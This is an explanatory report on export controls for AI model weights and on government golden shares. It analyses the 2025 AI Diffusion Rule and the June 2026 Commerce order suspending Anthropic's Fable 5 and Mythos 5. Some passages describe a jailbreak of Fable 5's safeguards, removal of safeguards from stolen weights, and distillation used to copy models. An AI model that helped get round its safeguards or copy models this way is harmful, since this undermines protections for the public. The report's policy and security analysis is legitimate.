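# Export controls on AI model weights and government share vetoes as ways to keep AI capability at home

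## What it means to keep AI capability at home, and the two instruments

Export controls on AI model weights and government golden shares are two legal instruments a state can use to try to stop its leading AI developers from taking their capability abroad. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's code can run the model. Under an export control, a developer needs an export license from the government before sending a controlled item abroad or releasing it to certain foreigners. A golden share requires one company to get the government's consent before making certain listed decisions.

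Both instruments are older than AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS first put model weights on its control list in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The best-known recent golden share is the one the US government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company.

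### Model weights, and why a copy moves so easily

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Engineers first design the operations and their arrangement, called the architecture, and write it in code. Before training, the program produces nonsense. The developer trains it by feeding it enormous quantities of data while an algorithm scores the outputs and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve them. The weights are the final values of those numbers.

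The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it targeted weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Architecture and code are often public, or competitors can work them out, but competitors cannot produce equivalent weights without thousands of advanced chips and several months of training. RAND (2024), a US research organization, also focused its study of AI security on weights, because they hold in one file the results of everything the developer spent on computing power, data and better algorithms. A thief who has the file needs only the architecture and enough chips to run the model.

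Model weights cost far more to make than to move. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has weights that fill 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Cloudflare's *What is AWS data transfer pricing?* lists Amazon's cloud service as charging $0.09 per gigabyte for the first ten terabytes that a customer sends out to the internet. At that rate, sending Kimi K3 anywhere in the world would cost about $140, and it would take about twenty minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. The training and transfer figures are for different models, so the ratio between them, around 3.5 million to one, is only a rough guide.

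A model's size and hardware requirements make it harder to copy and use. A security team is more likely to notice terabytes leaving a network than a short document, which RAND counts as an advantage for the defender. Kimi K3 is free to download, but running it takes a powerful server with many advanced chips, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The hardware requirement offers limited protection, though, because chips can be rented. On the day the weights came out, seven providers were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services.

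Unlike the theft of a machine, copying a model's weights leaves the owner with the original, and the owner may not know that a copy exists. The copy also cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about weights that a developer has released on purpose, and it applies equally to leaked weights. For this reason, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares openly released models to encryption, which spread around the world as software, and contrasts them with centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count.

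### Using a model and holding it

Most people who use a closed-weight model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, have no access to the weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, suspend a customer or withdraw the model.

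Someone who holds the weights escapes all of that. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are in the weights, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary who obtained the weights could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to obtain licenses before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that access to one of them returned on July 1. No government could cut off the downloaded copies of Kimi K3 in this way.

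Access through an API appeals to the home state because foreigners pay for the capability and the state can still take it away. BIS built the AI Diffusion Rule on this reasoning. The rule controlled where the most advanced weights could be stored but placed no new restriction on use through apps and APIs. The state's power to cut off access worries everyone else, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

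Hosting falls somewhere between using a model and holding its weights. A developer may put its weights on a foreign partner's servers to give nearby customers faster service. Those customers get only API access, but the partner has the file on its own machines. How much access the partner has to the file depends on encryption, contracts and who runs the data center.

### Six routes out of the country

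AI capability can leave a country when a developer sends model weights abroad, publishes them, moves abroad, or is sold to a foreign buyer. It can also leave when foreigners use the model from abroad, when staff take their know-how to another country, or when somebody steals the model or uses its outputs to copy it.

Sending a copy of a model's weights abroad is often ordinary business. In 2025, BIS accepted that US developers might need to store models at foreign facilities to serve customers well. But it also held that every such copy raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls.

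When someone abroad uses a model hosted at home, the answers cross the border but the model stays where it is. Whether this counts as losing capability is debatable. A foreign ministry that uses a US model to find flaws in its own software gains a real benefit for as long as it has access. Export law has traditionally focused on things that move. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to that advice.

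Know-how is harder to contain. RAND points out that the architecture is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, small enough for a departing engineer to remember, and that many more employees need to know it. Researchers also remember which experiments failed, which saves a new employer money. The EAR can cover some of this know-how through its deemed export rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer from India, for instance, the rule counts this as an export to India.

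A sale transfers a company's weights, code, staff and contracts together, and no file has to cross a border on the day the deal closes. The company could also keep its owners but move its headquarters, or leave everything it already has in place and train its next model in another country.

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone at once. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer needed no license for weights it had published, because BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being.

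Theft has precedents. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Distillation is a subtler way to copy a model, in which a customer asks it a great many questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives the second some of the first's ability. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of the two Anthropic models that the June order covered. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends reported the accusation in July 2026.

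An instrument that requires a company to ask permission will mostly affect the company's own decisions, such as sending weights to a partner, selling itself or publishing its weights. It will have much less effect on theft and resignations, because the company does not choose to be robbed and cannot forbid an employee to leave.

### Two aims that look alike

People who want to control AI exports may have either of two goals. Denial means keeping the capability out of hostile hands. Retention means keeping the company, its researchers, its training runs and its weights inside the country, along with the jobs, the taxes and the government's power to give orders. A well-guarded copy of the weights in an allied country does little to undermine denial, but a strict believer in retention would object to it. If a developer moved its headquarters from California to Canada, the United States would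 lose a good deal, while its adversaries would gain almost nothing.

US policy has mostly aimed to deny AI capability to adversaries. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, undersecretary Jeffery Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted foreign countries while keeping it from adversaries, as quoted in Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule had treated 18 allies and partners as low risk, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in it that US leadership might require American companies to build large computing clusters abroad.

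Yet the rule was also partly about retention. US data-center companies that wanted a standing authorization to install advanced chips around the world would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Denial alone cannot explain that requirement, since computing power in Britain or Japan would not have counted toward the US half.

Smaller countries have more reason to care about retention. If a state has one or two strong developers, it is most likely to lose them through a friendly purchase by a richer ally, which a policy of denial would allow. The June order also gave such states fresh evidence of what it means to depend on foreign models. At the G7 summit that month, according to Mondaq, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch."

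Whether the aim is retention or denial affects how one judges the instruments. A license rule that lets weights flow to London leaves a gap in retention but works as its drafters intended if the aim is denial.

### An export license and a golden share

Export licensing applies to an item and to anyone who holds it, whether that is the developer, a cloud company or a customer with a copy. The regulator describes the item in a control list, and anyone who wants to send a matching item abroad then needs permission unless an exception applies. Under the EAR, a license may also be needed after the item has left, either to reexport it from one foreign country to another or to transfer it between parties in the same foreign country. The regulator can grant a license, refuse it or attach security conditions. Licensing depends on a workable description of the item, which is difficult to write for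 AI models. BIS used the number of operations in training as a stand-in for a model's capability, and acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

A golden share gives a government a veto over certain decisions of one company. It is a special share, often with no economic value, that comes with a list of reserved matters, the decisions the company may not take without the golden shareholder's consent. The list might include a sale, a move of the headquarters or a transfer of technology abroad. It can also cover things that no export control list describes, such as where the company trains its next model, and nobody has to define a model or count its operations. But the share binds only the company that issued it, not its competitors or former employees. The government must also acquire the share, usually by bargaining over something else the company wants.

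A golden share, unlike an ordinary public stake, typically gives the state control but no money. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. Kalash wants any such stake to be passive, held by a separate fund with its voting rights capped or suspended, because a government that is at once shareholder, customer and regulator has a conflict of interest. With a golden share, the state typically has no dividend to protect, but it still has a conflict of interest because it can demand favors in exchange for its consent.

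### The example company

An invented developer, called the example company, allows a comparison of the two instruments on the same facts.

- It is a US corporation with its headquarters in the United States and no parent company above it. It sells access to its models through a website and an API, to customers at home and abroad.
- It owns a research subsidiary in London, whose staff work on current models and want the weights on their own servers.
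- It has a hosting partner with headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, which would run the company's models in its own data centers and would need a copy of the weights to do so.
- Model A is closed-weight and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.
- Model B took 2 × 10^26 operations. The company has kept it closed so far and may publish its weights.
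- A foreign buyer wants to acquire the whole company.

Both models lie above 10^26 operations, the line that BIS drew in the AI Diffusion Rule, so the difference that matters is the plan to publish B. The London subsidiary is in one of the 18 countries that the rule treated as low risk, but the hosting partner, in the United Arab Emirates, is not. The company also owns the subsidiary and can give it orders, whereas the hosting partner answers to its own owners. The buyer could take control of both models while every copy of the weights stayed on a server in the United States.

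## How the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule controlled closed model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt mostly with advanced chips, and its part on model weights was fairly short. A developer that wanted to send weights abroad had to check whether the rule covered the model, who would receive the weights and where, and whether an exception applied. If no exception applied to a covered model, the developer had to apply for a license, and officials would start from a presumption of approval or denial.

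BIS called off enforcement two days before companies had to comply, so no developer has had to follow these steps. Any judgment of how well they would have worked can only be based on the legal text.

### Which models the rule covered

The rule added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of controlled items. The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters meant every value a model learns in training. The entry excluded published weights, so it applied only to closed-weight models. The example company's Model B would have stayed under control until the company published its weights.

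Developers had to count the training operations themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security included the main training run and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. In the Bureau's example, a single network layer with N weights takes about 2N operations to pass one piece of training data forward and about 4N to pass the correction back, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6 × N × D operations. By the same arithmetic, a simple model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data.

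A simple count of training operations would have been easy to get around. A developer could train a large closed model, have it write training text for a smaller one, and export the smaller one, which would have gained some of the large model's ability with far fewer operations. BIS therefore required that if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it too. Suppose the example company trained a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of them on text written by Model A. The count would include Model A's 3 × 10^26 operations, so the small model would need a license as well.

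BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because it thought a lower one would achieve nothing. Developers already stored smaller models all over the world, and foreign suppliers offered comparable ones. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The threshold could also rise. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable published model on a range of common benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. If officials had decided that matching the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations, for instance, the entry would not have covered either of the example company's models. A developer could rely on official guidance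 to make this judgment or ask BIS to classify the model. Better training methods could not lower the threshold again.

### Who would receive the weights, and where

For a model above the threshold, the rule required a license to export the weights to any country, including Canada and Britain. It also covered reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Whether a developer actually had to apply depended on where the recipient was located, where it had its headquarters, and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. BIS considered the parent company because press and other public reports had described Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not reach.

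The rule gave the best treatment to recipients from the listed partner countries. Besides the United States, these were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and where companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its allies.

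The rule treated Macau and the countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5 most strictly. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The remaining countries, including the United Arab Emirates, India, Israel and Poland, fell in between.

### License Exception AIA

A license exception lets an exporter that meets its conditions export without applying for a license. The rule created Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only exception available for model weights. A developer could use it if the recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent were both in listed partner countries, the recipient was outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and the storage location met security conditions.

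So the recipient did not have to be located in a partner country. The example company could have sent Model A to its subsidiary in London or kept a copy in its own data center in Abu Dhabi, Nairobi or São Paulo. It could not have used the exception to give the same file to its hosting partner from the United Arab Emirates, even if the partner's building was next door and more secure.

The rule required no certificate for weights exported under the exception, but exporters had to keep records of their use of it. A company that used the exception to receive advanced chips had to sign a certificate, and for large orders the exporter had to file it with BIS.

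### The security conditions for storage

To use the exception, a developer had to store the weights in a facility that met the requirements in three paragraphs of a longer set of data center guidelines. Bureau of Industry and Security officials took much of the content from standards the US government already applied to its own suppliers.

The rule required the data center to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the standard security levels for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data, plus some further controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

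The rule also required the weights to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator had to examine every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and cap its outgoing data rate at what it needed to do its job. If that rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow, well-defined set of functions, such as answering questions. Extracting a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, in six months takes about 100 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Most useful interfaces would therefore have been restricted to such functions.

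The remaining paragraph required the operator to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and to run a program to detect insider threats. The operator could not give unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists, or to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country. People who had worked for companies from those places needed extra vetting.

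The exception did not make clear whether its storage conditions applied to the London subsidiary. The regulation's wording seems to apply them to weights anywhere outside the United States, but BIS's guidelines for approved data-center operators applied them only to facilities outside the listed partner countries. A careful lawyer would have told the subsidiary to comply. The deadline for meeting the conditions was January 15, 2026, eight months after the deadline for the rest of the rule.

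### When a license was necessary

A developer that could not use the exception had to apply for a license, and officials would start from a presumption of denial for most recipients in such cases. Applicants could try to overcome that presumption, so it was not a ban. BIS wanted the presumption to ensure that officials examined each recipient's security and the risk that it would pass the weights on. It argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model's full range of abilities, and that nobody could prevent further copying afterward.

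BIS described the presumption in three ways. The regulation presumed denial for recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed partner countries. One passage of the preamble, the explanation published with the regulation, presumed denial for destinations outside the list and approval for those on it. Another passage presumed denial for every application involving weights. Because the regulation has legal force and the preamble only helps to interpret it, the table below follows the regulation and uses the preamble only for points the regulation doesn't address.

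| Who would receive Model A's weights | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The example company's own subsidiary | London | No license needed under exception AIA, if storage is secure enough |
| The example company's own data center | United Arab Emirates | No license needed under exception AIA, if storage is secure enough |
| The hosting partner from the United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | License needed, denial presumed |
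| A British subsidiary of a United Arab Emirates company | London | License needed, denial presumed |
| The example company's own office | China | License needed, denial presumed |

If the London subsidiary's server room did not meet the security conditions, the example company could still have applied for a license, and according to the preamble, officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of approval.

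### Employees

Without an exemption, the deemed export rule would have required US developers to get licenses for many of their foreign researchers in the United States. The Diffusion Rule exempted permanent, regular employees of any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a listed partner country. The example company could have let a Chinese or Indian citizen on its permanent staff in California work directly with Model A's weights. The exemption did not cover temporary contractors, or employees taking a copy of the weights to another country, which would have been an ordinary export.

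### Models trained abroad on American technology

Developers could easily have avoided a rule that covered only weights from the United States by training elsewhere, so BIS added section 734.9(l) to the EAR. This was a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to items made abroad with US technology or equipment. Such rules were written with factories in mind. BIS applied the idea to AI by treating a data center as the plant, its chips and servers as major components, and the model's weights as the product. If the chips were of a controlled type and subject to the EAR, the weights were subject to the EAR too, whatever their destination.

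BIS argued that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology. Controlled weights also stayed controlled if someone fine-tuned them on other hardware or compressed them.

Weights subject to the EAR did not always need a license, because the same exception was available. Suppose a French company trained a closed model of this size in France on controlled chips. It could have sent the weights to its German subsidiary under exception AIA, but it would have needed a US license to send them to a bank in Brazil, and the application would probably have been denied. The rule would have covered that transfer even though no American company took part and nothing had passed through the United States.

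BIS would therefore still have had jurisdiction over the example company's next model if the company had trained it in London on the same kind of chips.

### What developers and their customers could still do

BIS put no new restriction on using a model through an app or an API. The example company could have kept selling access to Model A to customers abroad, subject to existing export and sanctions rules. Companies that BIS had approved to run large data centers abroad could also sell API access and rent out computing power for running models. BIS said it would prohibit these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

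The entry covered a model's weights but not its architecture, its code or its developers' methods. BIS thought an adversary could not use these without either the weights or the chips to produce new ones. That argument is reasonable for an adversary who is short of chips, but weaker for a competitor with plenty of chips, who could gain a lot from knowing how the model was built.

The rule also did not stop the sale of a company. The foreign buyer could have acquired the example company without a license from BIS, since no weights had to cross a border. But if its new ultimate parent had been in Brazil, for example, the company could no longer have used exception AIA to send its next model to its own subsidiary in London. It would have needed a license, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Its permanent staff in California would have kept their exemption,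 which required only a headquarters in the United States. With a Japanese buyer, the company could still have used exception AIA.

These provisions fit the aim BIS set out in the preamble, where it said it wanted advanced models to be "diffused more broadly in a structured, staged manner." Holding back each new generation for a while would give the government and developers time to understand its risks and work out safeguards. Foreigners could still use the models through APIs, and US companies could store weights near their customers in any country outside the embargoed group. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 25 embargoed destinations, so US companies could store their own weights in most of the world.

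The controls on weights therefore did far more to deny them to certain foreign recipients than to keep the weights at home. A state that wanted to keep its developers' weights at home would have needed a quite different rule, probably one without exception AIA.

### Penalties

Breaches of the rule, which set no fines of its own, would have fallen under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR. The act allows a civil fine per violation of up to $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For a willful violation, a court can impose a criminal fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also revoke a company's licenses and bar it from exporting.

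A fine of $300,000 is trivial for a leading developer, so a lot would depend on the value of the transaction. Nobody has had to decide what a copy of a model's weights is worth for this purpose. If BIS went by the cost of training, the maximum fine for a model like Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train, would be almost $1 billion. A transfer to a company's own subsidiary has no price, and the company would argue that the flat amount applied.

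Losing the right to export might have hurt more. BIS warned approved data-center operators that it could withdraw their status and deny them chips or licenses if they broke its conditions. It also told cloud providers that they might be aiding a violation if they helped certain foreign-owned customers train a controlled model. Cutting off chips would probably have been BIS's most useful threat against a foreign developer with no US offices.

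### Three objections

When the Trump administration dropped the rule, its first complaint was the burden on companies. Star Tribune quotes the Commerce Department saying the requirements would have "stifled American innovation," and according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS now called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic." Under the previous administration, BIS had expected the whole rule, chips included, to add about 800 submissions to its workload. It estimated that a license application would take just under 30 minutes, so even if every submission had been an application, they would have taken about 400 hours in total.

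That estimate is far too low as a measure of the cost, because it covers filling in forms but leaves out legal advice, the annual security assessments and any rebuilding of data centers. But the complaint was mostly about chips, which many companies buy and sell. The controls on weights applied only to the few developers with closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and those developers already had strong reasons to protect the weights. BIS had also tried to limit the burden by leaving smaller models alone and giving companies four months to prepare. Mondaq reports that several prominent US technology firms attacked the rule while other AI companies publicly supported it.

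The administration's other main complaint was that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status," as quoted by the research firm Kharon. The list of partners included only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union and left out NATO allies such as Poland, Portugal and Greece. A US company could have stored Model A's weights in Warsaw, while a Polish company in the same city would have faced a presumption of denial.

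BIS argued that every copy of the weights held abroad carried risk, even in an allied country. This supports a global license requirement better than it supports the particular list of countries. BIS gave its two criteria for choosing countries, but the rule did not explain the choice for each country. Unlisted governments could get a chip allowance up to twice as large by giving security assurances, but the rule offered them nothing similar for weights.

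BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, though some object that it is a poor measure of danger. The agency cited research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more compute tend to perform better. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so a company could know in advance whether a model would need a license.

These are good reasons for using compute to compare models of the same kind and period, but they are weaker for models built in different ways. BIS noted that closed-weight developers had found better algorithms, which gave them more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed number of operations would let through stronger models each year. The rule also opened with the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help people without expertise make weapons. Such a specialized model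 might need far fewer than 10^26 operations. The moving line did not solve this, because it could only take models off the list and it relied on general benchmarks, which measure how capable a model is, not how much harm it could do.

### From publication to removal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before its publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Companies did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

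A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule remained legally in effect for another year and a half. BIS sent a draft final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Commerce argued that its announcement was only the start of a process. In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, agreed that this was true of the planned repeal. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was final and itself counted as a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It also confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

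During that period, a developer that sent controlled weights to a partner in the United Arab Emirates without a license would have broken a regulation that was still in force. Its only protection would have been the government's public promise not to enforce the regulation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally ended the controls on closed model weights with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it published and put into effect on November 19. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, along with section 734.9(l) and License Exception AIA. Its new controls cover chips and access to computing power, and none replaces the entry for weights.

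BIS stated in the November rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." No developer had to classify a model under 4E091 or prove that its storage was secure, and the January 2026 deadline for the storage conditions passed without consequence. Because there were no licensing decisions or enforcement cases, it is unknown how often officials would have overridden a presumption of denial, or whether BIS could have caught a developer that copied its weights abroad without seeking authorization.

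## Export control by letter: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

While the AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced, the Commerce Department used a letter to control two AI models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. This is a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a named item or transaction. Within hours, both models were offline everywhere.

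### How a letter creates a license requirement

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, almost anything located in the United States is "subject to the EAR," including items not described on the Commerce Control List, which are labeled EAR99. Published software and information fall outside the regulations. BIS has jurisdiction to require a license for any item subject to the EAR, but that status alone does not mean an item needs one.

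An is-informed letter applies that jurisdiction to one company. Lutnick relied on BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It allows BIS to tell a company that specific exports of any item subject to the EAR need a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Officials review applications for these licenses with a presumption of denial.

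BIS therefore did not need ECCN 4E091, the list entry for model weights that it was declining to enforce. The letter named the models, so nobody had to count training operations or decide what makes a model advanced.

Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They covered dealings with specific customers, and public restrictions often followed. Commerce had never sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

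### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

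Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license before Anthropic could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Broadly, a foreign person is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and had no end date.

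Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so the shutdown also cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's staff then met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

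On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter, which listed more than 100 US institutions that could use Mythos 5 again and removed the license requirement for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes some sense, since the government knew exactly who would be using it.

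Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners. Anthropic could serve foreigners again because Commerce had withdrawn the requirement, and it never had to run a licensing system for them.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not give the facts behind this risk. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak.

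David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon." Kessler, the BIS undersecretary, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

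Anthropic replied on the evening of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

By June 30, Anthropic had added that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every model it tested could do the same, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign intelligence services could get elsewhere anything they lost when Fable 5 was withheld. But the company was testing its own product, and the government has not published comparable results.

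Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Some observers suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein also reported that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act, so none of this proves retaliation. But an order to a single company invites suspicion that a rule for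 all developers would not.

### Two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The text on GovInfo allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export." An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

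The provision covers only technology the government has identified through a separate process that includes a public comment period. Lutnick acted three days after the models came out, which left no time for comment. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked on what basis Commerce could skip that process. The objection is serious because the statute ties these controls to technology already identified, though Commerce could answer that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait.

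The second ground was section 744.22, which requires no public comment but covers particular countries. The order, however, applied to a Canadian programmer as much as to a Russian intelligence officer. The law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026) found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the diversion risk a factual basis in the public record, but it found no precedent for responding with a worldwide license requirement.

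The best argument for such breadth is that a foreign agent could open an account in any country under a false name. That risk might justify a temporary worldwide limit on a service that cannot verify its users, but it does little to explain why Anthropic needed a license for its own researchers, whose identities it knew.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Both grounds allow Commerce to control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If sending answers to a foreign user is not an export of the model, most of the June order had no legal basis.

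Under the EAR, sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. Inside the country, the deemed export rule applies only to a release of technology or source code. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code orally or in writing.

A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing. By that standard, using a model is like using a search engine, which gives people results without revealing the ranking formula.

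BIS used similar reasoning in its 2009, 2011 and 2014 advisory opinions on cloud computing, which did not count remote use of software as an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on BIS's website in 2026. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Critics of the June order take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

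The government's strongest reply is that access gradually transfers a model's capability through distillation, even though the weights stay where they are. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories copy its models this way.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, which a computer produces from source code that people can read. An engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, with difficulty, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. The essay therefore doubts that the possibility of laborious extraction can turn access to a model into a release.

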